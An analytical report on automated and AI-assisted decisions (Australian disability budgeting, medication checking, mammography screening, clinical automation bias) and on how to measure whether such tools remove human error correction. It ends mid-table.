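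If a man needs four hours of help a day and the assessor records two, the tribunal can have his needs assessed again. But if the assessor correctly records four hours and the formula produces enough money for only three, the tribunal would find no error in the assessment or in how the formula was applied, and the man would still be an hour short. The department emphasizes that the tribunal will keep the same powers as the original decision-maker, while the Guardian reported that it would no longer be able to alter a plan or restore funding. Both can be true if the original decision-maker can't change the amount either.

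Brennan and colleagues report that the agency's original decision changed in 73% of the NDIS cases brought to the tribunal in 2024–25, a year when new cases rose by 77%. They regard this as proof that the tribunal is an essential safeguard. The 73% figure doesn't show how often the agency makes mistakes overall, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some decisions may have changed because of new evidence. But it does suggest that limiting what the tribunal can change would leave many people with decisions that it would now correct.

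A separate law allows the agency to automate other decisions. As introduced, the bill would have let computer programs exercise discretion, and only the agency's chief executive could have replaced a program's decision with a better one. Brennan and colleagues warned in May 2026 that ordinary staff would be unable to fix mistakes they noticed and that every request would have to go through one office. In July the government proposed an amendment requiring the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026). The department says the automation is for administrative work such as processing claims and payments. Parliament passed the law on August 19. *Will the New NDIS Law Leave People Behind?* (Hay, 2026) lists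 some automated administrative actions among the changes that took effect on August 27.

Nobody yet knows how often the new budgets will be wrong. In August the agency was still running mock assessments to refine the formula. The consultation paper says the assessment method has been independently validated, but Weisenberger (2026) reports in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* that a researcher disputes this in a submission to the Senate.

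Since July 2024, Australia has used an algorithm to help set the support that older people receive at home and in other aged care services. Brennan and colleagues report that assessors must accept its result. By March 2026 there had been 834 requests for review, and demand for advocacy services had risen by half. The Commonwealth Ombudsman is investigating. The review requests and the demand for advocacy show dissatisfaction, but we can't judge the tool's accuracy from them without knowing how many assessments were made and how the reviews turned out.

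### Are the agencies' reasons good ones?

Agencies say that automation makes decisions more consistent. The Australian health department argues that planners have no standard way to record disability needs, which leads to inconsistent budgets and more disputes. This is a serious problem that a standard interview could well reduce. But consistency is only valuable if the rule is sound. Robodebt treated people with the same annual income alike, and so billed people with irregular earnings for money they didn't owe. A bad formula harms everyone whose circumstances it misjudges, not just the people one careless planner deals with. A single formula should also be easier to repair, as Hedden and Raghavan argue of shared algorithms, but Australia took four years to correct Robodebt.

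The argument that automation saves time is strongest when the check involves a simple fact. Brennan and colleagues give the example of a benefit that depends only on whether someone appears in a citizenship database, which a computer can check faster than a person and at least as accurately. In other cases, the agency may save time partly by passing work on to its clients. Robodebt recipients had to search for old payslips, and people in Indiana had to resubmit documents and wait on the phone.

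Discretion also allows favoritism. Employees of the Boston Housing Authority bent the rules for applicants they liked, and a computed result would have made that harder. It is plausible that automation reduces favoritism, but none of the benefit cases measured this. The Indiana results show that a rule applied to everyone can still do the most damage in poor counties.

Agencies also automate to save money. An executive of the disability agency told a Senate committee that its modeling showed savings from the new planning system, CathNews reported. Those savings could come from less paperwork and fewer disputes, or from smaller budgets for disabled people. An agency that counts lower spending as success has little reason to look for people it has underpaid.

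## Do clinicians still catch earlier errors when a model advises them?

Clinicians usually catch more errors with a model's help, but when the model is wrong they miss errors they would otherwise have caught. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening did no worse when software did much of the second radiologist's work. Corrections are easier to judge in medicine than in the courts, since a missed tumor is usually found later and a pharmacist can check a dose against the drug's label.

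### From the prescriber to the nurse

When a hospital doctor orders a drug, other staff transcribe and verify the order, a pharmacist dispenses the drug and a nurse gives it to the patient. *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events* (Leape, Bates and colleagues, 1995) studied this process in 11 units of two Boston hospitals for six months in 1993. Nurse investigators visited the units at least daily, read every patient's record and asked staff about mistakes. They found 334 errors that had harmed a patient or could have.

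| Where the error began | Errors | Intercepted | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's order | 130 | 63 | 48% |
| Transcription | 40 | 13 | 33% |
| Pharmacy | 38 | 13 | 34% |
| Giving the drug | 126 | 2 | 2% |

Nurses caught 55 of the 63 intercepted ordering errors and pharmacists caught the other eight. When a nurse gave a drug incorrectly, no one was left to catch the mistake. The difference was just as large among wrong doses alone, where staff intercepted 70% of those that doctors ordered but only 6% of those that arose at the bedside.

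The 48% is a catch rate, which the research on prosecutors could not provide, but it is probably too high because investigators could easily miss an error that nobody noticed and that did no harm. This problem is worse in studies that count only the errors pharmacists detect. *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care* reports this limitation in its own figures from Saudi Arabia.

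To catch a wrong order, a later checker also needs something independent to compare it with. *Characteristics of medication errors with parenteral cytotoxic drugs* examined 60 errors with injected chemotherapy, 25 of which began when the doctor's prescription was written or transcribed. In all 25, the drug reached the patient. The most common mistake was too high a dose. If a pharmacist prepares a wrong order exactly as written, the label on the bag will match the order, and a nurse who compares the two will find nothing wrong. The study covered only errors that were discovered and investigated, so it does not show how often nurses and pharmacists stop such orders.

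Software was part of this chain before language models were. In *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control*, a study of a Chinese center that mixes intravenous drugs, pharmacists rechecked prescriptions that review software had already approved. They found problems in 0.24% of about 40,000 prescriptions under the usual arrangement, and in 1% of a similar number after the center gave pharmacists a larger role. The prescriptions in the two groups may have differed, but the fourfold increase suggests that the software missed many errors, and that pharmacists caught more of them when the center organized the work around finding them.

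### Two radiologists and an arbiter

In most European breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, and if they disagree, a third, the arbiter, decides. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads it. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms for which the second reader did not know the first reader's conclusion. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers found 82 more by recalling another 612 women for tests, most of whom did not have cancer.

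To calculate a catch rate, researchers also need to know how many cancers both readers missed. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* includes cancers that appeared after a clear mammogram. A single reader detected 63.9% of the cancers, and two readers who discussed their disagreements detected 68.6%. Out of 100 cancers, the first reader missed about 36 and the second reading caught about 5 of them, a catch rate of 13%.

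If the two readers' misses had been unrelated, the second would have caught about 64% of what the first missed. The chain model's formula for unaided reviewers gives a correlation of about 0.8 between their misses. Much of this correlation comes from tumors that are invisible on the image or start growing after it is taken, rather than from shared habits. But even before AI, the second reader was a weaker check than an independent one would have been. A tool that finds different cancers than radiologists do could therefore add more than a second radiologist does.

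The arbiter cannot recover a cancer that both readers missed, because those cases never reach arbitration. Few cases of any kind reach it. In a Scottish audit of women with symptoms (*Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, 2024), an experienced team disagreed about 0.7% of mammograms and a less experienced team about 2.5%. Discussion can also overturn a correct judgment. In the comparison of one and two readers, the consensus discussion dismissed a cancer that the first reader had spotted.

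A second reading is less useful when the second reader copies the first. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that second readers find more cancers, and recall more women, when they cannot see the first reader's opinion. UK systems still let the second reader look up that opinion.

### Doctors undid little of an algorithm's bias

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) contains one of the earliest measurements of whether people correct an algorithm. The study examined how a large academic hospital chose patients with complex needs for a program that gave them extra nursing help. A commercial algorithm scored everyone. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program and referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received information from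 the patients' records and decided whether the program would help them.

The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year and used them as a measure of need. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care. They therefore had to be sicker to receive the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

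The doctors could have offset this by enrolling the sickest patients at each score. Obermeyer and colleagues measured how far the doctors did so by comparing the patients who enrolled with the patients that other rules would have chosen.

| Way of choosing patients | Black share of those enrolled |
|---|---|
| At random among patients with the same score | 18.3% |
| The doctors' actual choices | 19.2% |
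| The sickest patients at each score | 26.9% |
| The sickest patients whatever their score | 29.2% |

The doctors' choices raised the Black share of enrolled patients by 0.9 percentage points out of a possible 8.6, so roughly 90% of the correctable bias remained. That increase could be due to chance (p = 0.83). Enrollment also depended on factors outside the doctors' control, such as a patient's insurance and clinic, so the doctors may have tried to correct more of the bias than they managed to.

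These doctors could see how ill a patient was and had the authority to enroll them. But they may have had no sign that something was wrong with the scores, because a doctor who considers one patient at a time cannot easily see that Black patients across the hospital are sicker than white patients with the same score. Repairing the algorithm achieved much more. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost. This reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

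### Radiologists who followed wrong suggestions

In the care program, doctors failed to correct a bias they probably could not see. A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues tested whether radiologists would reject wrong advice when the evidence against it was in front of them. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded each on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. For each mammogram, they also saw a grade that supposedly came from a new AI system but was written by the researchers. The first 10 of these grades were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

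| Experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, regards this as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but warns against applying the figures directly to practice. The AI was fictitious, and it was wrong in 30% of the later cases. The comparison is also between right and wrong suggestions, so part of the difference comes from how much the right ones helped readers.

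Other experiments suggest that wrong advice is worse than none. In a simulation with 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, right advice greatly improved decisions and wrong advice reduced accuracy below its unaided level. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) used written cases to test models with a systematic bias. *AI Consilium* (2026), a review of this research, reports that the biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and that visual explanations did not remove the effect. Accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points from an unaided 73%. The explanations helped little, even though they should let a clinician see that the model relied on the wrong feature.

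### Doctors with a language model

Results from experiments with language models are more mixed. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, and half of the physicians could use a large language model. The median score was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, yet the physicians who could use it gained almost nothing from it, which is the opposite of automation bias.

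Later trials found larger gains. *AI Consilium* reports that in a 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI helped whether it gave the first or second opinion. Neither trial found that physicians with the model reliably outperformed the model alone.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of how incorrect AI advice affects diagnosis. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically, diagnosed six written cases. Consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations was optional, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases, and the course had warned about mistakes like these.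 Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given the altered advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three altered cases, the average loss in those cases was about 28 points.

The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, could measure that because their 46 dermatology physicians answered each question before seeing the model's answer and cited sources, and could then change their answers. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

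Physicians switched to the right answer in 64.3% of cases where they were wrong and the model was right, and kept the right answer in 64.6% of cases where they were right and the model was wrong. At those rates, the advice corrects more errors than it causes unless cases where only the model is wrong are at least about 1.8 times as common as cases where only the physician is wrong, and in this study they were less than a third as common.

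The average conceals a weakness. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether the cited sources supported the model's answer.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 76.9% | 34.8% |
| None supports the answer | 34.0% | 92.0% |

Checking sources is part of careful review, and it helped in most cases. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians changed 15 of 23 correct answers to incorrect ones. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so physicians who were already unsure of an answer may have been more willing to see support for the model's. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about tools that attach a police report or a medical guideline to a recommendation, since a reviewer may treat the attachment as a second piece of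 evidence.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial with real patients in which some specialists used the output of a chatbot that had helped prepare the patient's consultation. The researchers then tried to tell from the doctors' notes which of them had received this help, and did little better than chance. They consider this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. The result gives some reassurance, since it is good evidence against wholesale copying. But a doctor who deferred in a few difficult cases would hardly change the overall pattern, and those are the cases where a wrong suggestion is hardest to notice.

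### Pharmacists with a language model

Pharmacists who review prescriptions look for mistakes made at an earlier stage. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, had two junior pharmacists in Shanghai review 213 real prescriptions with and without a language model. Experts had judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate. The pharmacists caught 55% of these without the model and 98% with it, and the model halved their review time.

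The pharmacists also used their own judgment on the model's warnings, correctly dismissing 10 of its 15 false alarms, though they accepted the other five and wrongly rejected one genuine warning. But the model flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions, so the study could not test whether the pharmacists would have caught an error that the model missed. The sample also happened to contain no dangerous drug interactions. Liu and colleagues recognize that busy pharmacists may stop looking closely at unflagged prescriptions, and they recommend auditing these regularly.

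Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, used a less accurate model and harder cases. Six pharmacists in Singapore looked for 91 errors that the researchers had written into 40 complex patient histories. Pharmacists identified 46% alone and 61% with the model, although the difference was not statistically significant. For dosing errors, accuracy fell from 52% to 43% with the model. The researchers suggest that the model was trained on general text and lacked the local dosing guidelines. If so, this gap made pharmacists worse at catching dosing errors.

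If a hospital gave this model to the pharmacist and then to the nurse, both could tend to miss wrong doses, which is the shared-tool problem from the chain model. None of these experiments tested two stages in a row.

### When AI took over part of the second reading

Breast screening provides the best test of whether an independent check matters. In 2021 and 2022, the Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by the standard two radiologists or with AI support. In the AI group, the software used its estimate of each woman's risk to send her mammogram to one radiologist or two, according to Lund University. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

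Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening failed to detect and that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

| Result | Two radiologists | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
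| Share of cancers that screening detected | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Most women in the AI group lost a second human reading. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarizes earlier results in which radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, which is possible only if most mammograms went to a single reader. When two radiologists read a mammogram, both used the same software, so their readings were no longer fully independent.

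On average this did no detectable harm. The ratio of interval cancers in the two groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Even an 18% increase is within the 20% margin that the researchers had set in advance for calling the new system no worse. The low catch rate of an unaided second reader may explain why so little was lost. The software also drew radiologists' attention to areas that both might have overlooked, which a second colleague often could not do.

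The improvement in detection warrants more caution. The published rates imply about 11 fewer interval cancers in the AI group but about 75 more cancers found at screening. Most of those extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within the next two years. Finding them early may have saved lives, but some may have been slow-growing tumors that would never have caused illness. The trial also tested sorting and marking together, so it cannot show whether a second radiologist who did not see the marks would have caught even more cancers.

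AI can also replace a reader without influencing the one who remains. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm study (Dembrower et al., 2023), two radiologists and an AI system each assessed the mammograms of about 55,000 women. One radiologist and the AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists. The AI resembles the separate tools in the chain model, because its mistakes did not shape the radiologist's first judgment.

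MASAI and the Dratsch experiment measured different things, though their results seem to conflict. Dratsch and colleagues measured what happens when the advice is wrong. MASAI's totals combined those cases with every case where the AI helped. A radiologist who would follow a wrong suggestion can still do better over a year of screening if the software is wrong rarely enough. As in the chain model, the remaining errors may also fall on different people, which the trial's totals would not show.

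### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for loss of skill among doctors at four centers in Poland. In late 2021, the centers introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all performed without the software. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

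Critics doubt that lost skill explains the fall. The study was observational, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so doctors may have found less because they were tired or hurried. Three months is also a short time for a specialist to lose a skill built over years.

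The detection rate with the software was about 25%, which is also lower than the 28.4% the same centers achieved before they had any AI. This supports the critics to some extent, because if the software helps doctors find adenomas, something else was probably reducing detection in the later period, such as the workload or a healthier group of patients. But that would not explain why the unaided rate was lower still. The study is a reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, though it can't show that AI had already weakened it.

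### The insurer between the doctor and the patient

US health insurers also review doctors' decisions, and here the model advises the insurer, which can withhold payment. After a hospital stay, a doctor may decide that an older patient needs several weeks in a nursing facility. If the patient has Medicare Advantage, a private plan that provides the public insurance for older people, the insurer decides how long to pay, and the patient can appeal. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, has used nH Predict, a tool that estimates the length of a patient's stay from the records of similar patients.

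Some of the most serious claims about the tool are still allegations. A class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023 accuses UnitedHealth of using the tool's predictions to override doctors and cut off care. The plaintiffs say more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth says the tool helps to plan care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the breach of contract and bad faith claims proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. If that is right, the employees who were supposed to check the predictions had little freedom to depart from them.

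In 2022, UnitedHealth's insurance arm denied 22.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay, up from 10.9% in 2020, according to company figures that a US Senate subcommittee published in October 2024. The company was automating more of its reviews in those years, but the figures do not show that a prediction caused any particular denial. In February 2024, Medicare's regulator told insurers that they may use an algorithm to predict a patient's length of stay but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone.

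The health research organization KFF found that patients in Medicare Advantage plans appealed 11.7% of denied requests for advance approval in 2023, and that insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials, so appeals changed nearly 10% of all denials. These figures cover all types of care and all insurers, whether or not they used a model, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But if half of all denials were wrong, appeals would have corrected only about a fifth of the wrong ones.

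## How could one measure whether a tool removes corrections?

To find out whether a tool removes corrections, researchers have to follow errors from the stage where they enter a case to the final outcome, and compare how many survive with and without the tool. Agencies usually collect figures that are easier to get, such as how often staff override the tool or how accurate one stage is, but neither measures how many errors survive to the final outcome.

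### What override rates and accuracy leave out

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations in each of two counties, and prosecutors in each county override 50 of them. In the first county, the tool is wrong 50 times and prosecutors override all 50 errors. In the second, it is wrong 200 times, and prosecutors override 25 of the errors but also reject 25 good recommendations. Both counties have an override rate of 5%, but the first ends up with no wrong decisions and the second with 200 (175 missed errors and 25 rejected good recommendations).

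A low override rate can therefore mean good advice or lost vigilance. The same is true of human advice. Baron and colleagues report that supervisors and judges in Michigan rarely disagree with an investigator who wants to place a child in foster care. Investigators may ask only in clear cases, or supervisors and judges may not examine the requests closely. High rates are ambiguous too. The bail judges who improved on their city's risk tool overrode it about as often as the judges who did worse. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases alongside the counts.

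Override counts also miss corrections that the tool prompts. If the tool flags an officer's mistake and the prosecutor acts on the flag, she corrects an error without overriding the tool.

Accuracy at one stage has a different weakness, because two people can be equally accurate but catch different shares of the errors. Suppose 100 of 200 charges are wrong. One prosecutor changes 70 of the wrong charges and 30 of the right ones, while a colleague changes 50 wrong and 10 right. Both are correct in 140 cases, but their catch rates are 70% and 50%. For this reason, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment on ways of presenting AI advice, measures people's readiness to raise an alarm separately from their ability to tell the two kinds of case apart. A stage's catch rate can also improve while the whole chain gets worse, as happened with the shared tool in the chain model.

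Measuring how hard people check also isn't enough to show whether a tool removes corrections. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents whose work contained silent defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often not in ways that would have exposed the defects. Their confidence was about the same on every task, though their success at finding defects varied a lot.

### Pass-through with the tool and without it

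For a whole chain, pass-through is the change in the final outcome per unit change in upstream error. The quantity of interest is

pass-through with the tool − pass-through without it

If the result is positive, the tool has removed more corrections than it added.

Suppose dispatchers send officers to calls roughly at random, so strict and careful officers see the same mix of cases. Suppose also that strict officers wrongly charge a felony in 30% of their arrests and careful officers in 10%.

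| | Felony convictions, strict officers | Felony convictions, careful officers | Difference | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 38% | 30% | 8 points | 8 / 20 = 0.40 |
| With the tool | 41% | 29% | 12 points | 12 / 20 = 0.60 |

The tool raises pass-through by 0.20, so 20 more of every 100 wrong charges end in a felony conviction. If the two kinds of officer make the same number of arrests, the overall conviction rate rises only from 34% to 35%, and a county that tracked only the overall rate would hardly notice.

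This calculation doesn't require knowing which charges were wrong. Because the officers meet similar cases, the 20-point difference in how often they charge felonies is enough. But the method assumes that the officers differ only in how they charge. If strict officers also write more persuasive reports, some of the 8 points comes from the writing.

Pass-through, like the catch rate, leaves out the correct charges that reviewers undo, so researchers should report those as well.

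### Giving the tool to one stage, both or neither

The ideal experiment would randomize the tool separately at two stages. For each arrest, one draw would decide whether the prosecutor sees the recommendation and another whether the judge does. With the numbers from the chain model, the four groups would look like this:

| Who sees the recommendation | Errors surviving, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.0 |
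| Prosecutor only | 12.4 |
| Judge only | 12.4 |
| Both | 19.9 |

Separate trials at each stage, with the other stage left unaided, would both find that the tool helps, since it removes 3.6 errors each time. A county could approve it twice on that evidence and end up with more errors than it started with. The harm appears only in the interaction:

both − prosecutor only − judge only + neither = 11.1

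If the two benefits added up, giving the tool to both the prosecutor and the judge would leave 8.8 errors, 11.1 fewer than the actual 19.9. Two separate tools with unrelated mistakes would leave 9.6 errors, 0.8 more than that sum predicts, because the judge has fewer errors left to catch once the prosecutor has improved. The other 10.3 errors come from sharing the same advice.

Randomly assigning officers gives researchers another source of upstream error that they can measure in all four groups, so they can estimate how much of that error reaches the final decision in each. They would also need to log what the tool would have recommended in cases where nobody saw its recommendation, and to keep the recommendation out of the prosecutor's memo when the judge is not supposed to see it.

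### How many cases would it take?

Detecting an interaction takes a large sample. The experiment above needs about 1,300 upstream errors to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point interaction at the usual 5% significance level. If one charge in ten is wrong, that means about 13,000 arrests. Detecting an interaction half as large would take four times as many arrests. Decisions by the same prosecutor also tend to be similar, which could easily double or triple the required sample.

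These figures assume that researchers know which charges were wrong. Reviewers would have to establish that from evidence such as body-camera footage and new interviews, without knowing which group a case was in. If researchers relied only on the difference between strict and careful officers, they would need about 230,000 arrests, because a 20-point difference in error rates is much less informative than a list of the errors. Baron and colleagues' Michigan data are roughly that size, though their study did not test a tool.

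Rare outcomes make the effect harder to measure. Only about 3.5% of investigated reports in Michigan end in foster care, so a trial with 10,000 investigations would contain about 350 placements, or fewer than 90 in each of the four groups.

A limited search, mainly of recent preprints, found no study that randomized AI advice at more than one stage of the same chain. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, 68 of them in real settings, but does not record how many stages received the tool.

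*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring this, but falls short. It reports two experiments on a recruitment platform where an AI system interviews candidates, a recruiter draws up a shortlist and a hiring manager makes the final decision. One experiment randomized whether recruiters saw a report of the AI interview. Managers passed 46% of the candidates shortlisted by recruiters who saw the report, compared with 29% of those shortlisted by recruiters who saw only résumés and a résumé score. The other experiment randomized 34,493 applications to a process with or without the AI interview. Finalists from the AI process passed 20 percentage points more often, but the estimate is imprecise because few applicants reached the last interview. Its standard error was 11.8 points, which gives a plausible range of about −3 to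 43 points.

The hiring managers never saw the AI reports in either experiment. The results are good evidence that new information at one stage can help, but they can't show what happens when the next stage gets the same information.

### People change as they use the tool

Most trials treat the hundredth recommendation like the first. Only 51 of the 274 in Wang and Baiocchi's review examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or lasted after the tool was gone. They propose measuring three things separately:

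- The immediate effect compares someone using the tool for the first time with someone who has never had it.
- The habituation effect compares a long-time user with a first-time user.
- The skilling effect compares someone who has just lost the tool after long use with someone who never had it.

The total effect of adopting the tool is the sum of its immediate effect and the habituation effect. If a tool first raises an office's catch rate by 10 points and habituation later lowers it by 15, the catch rate ends up 5 points lower than before the tool, even though a short trial would have shown an improvement.

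Randomly assigning a tool case by case can hide users' dependence on it. A prosecutor who depends on the tool may do badly in the cases where she doesn't have it, and because those cases are the comparison group, the tool looks more useful than it is. The Dane County bail trial randomized by case, and a test for this kind of carryover found none, but the researchers acknowledged that the test might have been too weak to detect it. Wang and Baiocchi instead propose giving some people the tool throughout, giving others no access, and having the rest gain or lose it on staggered dates.

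Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, describes a related problem. If the same people's performance falls from 90 to 85 with the tool and from 80 to 70 without it, the tool's apparent benefit grows from 10 points to 15 even though they are doing worse both with and without it. An office that tests its staff by switching the tool off for a day could mistake this decline for an improvement in the tool, so it needs a comparison with people who never used it.

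### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even in a perfectly randomized trial, researchers have to judge whether each decision was right, and the decision itself often prevents them from finding out. A court learns whether a defendant would have missed his hearing only if it releases him. This is the selective labels problem, and it also arises in medicine. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a final diagnosis exists only for patients whom someone chose to test.

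Suppose a court releases 70 of 100 defendants and 14 of them miss a hearing. If it had released everyone, anywhere from 14 to 44 could have missed one. Narrowing that range requires assumptions. The bail and foster care studies extrapolate from lenient decision-makers. One could instead assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records, but *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a judge may have acted on facts missing from the records. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) says that every method of filling in the missing outcomes depends on assumptions nobody can verify.

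Studies of corrections can often avoid the problem by choosing an outcome that doesn't depend on the decision. For example, a judge's decision to release Daniel Hale doesn't change whether he broke the lock. Reviewing the evidence takes more work than downloading rearrest records, but it measures the error itself. The Colorado trial's hospital records had a similar advantage.

Upstream filtering creates a second gap in the data. If the tool leads prosecutors to drop the weakest cases, the judge's decisions on the remaining cases may look more accurate even though she judges no better. Researchers can avoid this error by assigning every case to its group at the time of arrest and counting all of them, including those that prosecutors dropped. They can also give judges a fixed set of files regardless of what prosecutors decided, which isolates the judges' skill but no longer shows how the real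 chain of decisions performs.

### Faults and planted errors

A malfunction can serve as a natural experiment. The Allegheny fault let researchers compare workers' decisions under right and wrong scores, but only because they could reconstruct what the screen should have shown. An agency that stores both the displayed and the correct output can learn from its next fault. A fault that affected the display at only one stage would be the most useful here, because it would separate the two uses of the tool. But faults are rarely random, and they show whether staff catch the tool's errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than a police officer's.

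Planting errors gives researchers more control. They know which files are wrong, so they need no audit and have no missing outcomes. Prosecutors and judges could work through invented or closed files, since nobody should plant a false felony in a real defendant's case. A prosecutor would decide each file with or without a recommendation, and a judge would then receive that decision, also with or without a recommendation. If similarity among each person's decisions doubled the required sample to 2,600 errors, 130 prosecutors and 130 judges could supply it by reading 20 flawed files each, along with enough sound files that they wouldn't expect an error every time. This is feasible, as the median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 89 decision-makers.

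This method's weakness is its lack of realism. People who suspect a test may read more carefully than they would on a busy workday, and invented mistakes may be more obvious than real ones.

### Separating inherited bias from new bias

When the upstream problem is a disparity rather than a factual mistake, researchers also need to separate the disparity a stage adds from the disparity it inherits. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) provides a method that divides total discrimination into direct and systemic parts. Total discrimination is the gap between people from different groups who had the same qualifications at whatever starting point the researcher chooses. Direct discrimination is a difference in how a decision-maker treats people from different groups who have the same file. Systemic discrimination is the difference that arises because discrimination elsewhere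 has changed the files.

Suppose Black and white defendants behave alike, but 60% of the Black defendants and 40% of the white defendants have a criminal record, because Black people are policed more heavily. Prosecutors send 10% of defendants without a record to prison. Among defendants with a record, they send 50% of white defendants and 40% of Black defendants to prison, because they give less weight to the Black defendants' records.

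| | Prison rate |
|---|---|
| White defendants | 26% |
| Black defendants | 28% |
| Black defendants, if prosecutors treated them like white defendants with the same file | 34% |

Systemic discrimination is 34 − 26, or 8 points, and direct discrimination is 28 − 34, or −6 points. The total is 2 points because prosecutors offset three-quarters of the disparity they inherited. Researchers who compared only identical files, as in a conventional study, would find the −6 and conclude that prosecutors were biased against white defendants. A tool that made prosecutors treat identical files the same way would eliminate the direct discrimination and raise the total from 2 points to 8.

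Bohren and colleagues measure the parts with what they call an iterated audit. In an experiment from their 2024 draft, a language model wrote reference letters for résumés that were identical except for a male or female name, and the letters differed in their language. Then 296 hiring managers rated candidates. Changing only the name on an application made little difference, but women with the letters written for women got markedly lower ratings than women with the letters written for men. Nearly all of the disparity came from the letters, and the managers passed it on in their ratings.

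An earlier version of the paper, which Bohren and colleagues revised in December 2023, includes an experiment with two decision stages, a planted bias and no AI. The researchers randomly assigned 100 workers to two groups and had them complete a counting task. Recommenders then estimated each worker's output from a noisy measure that was, on average, 1 point too high for one group and 1 point too low for the other. Evaluators saw a recommender's estimate before making their own.

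| | Gap between groups | Pass-through of the 2-point bias |
|---|---|---|
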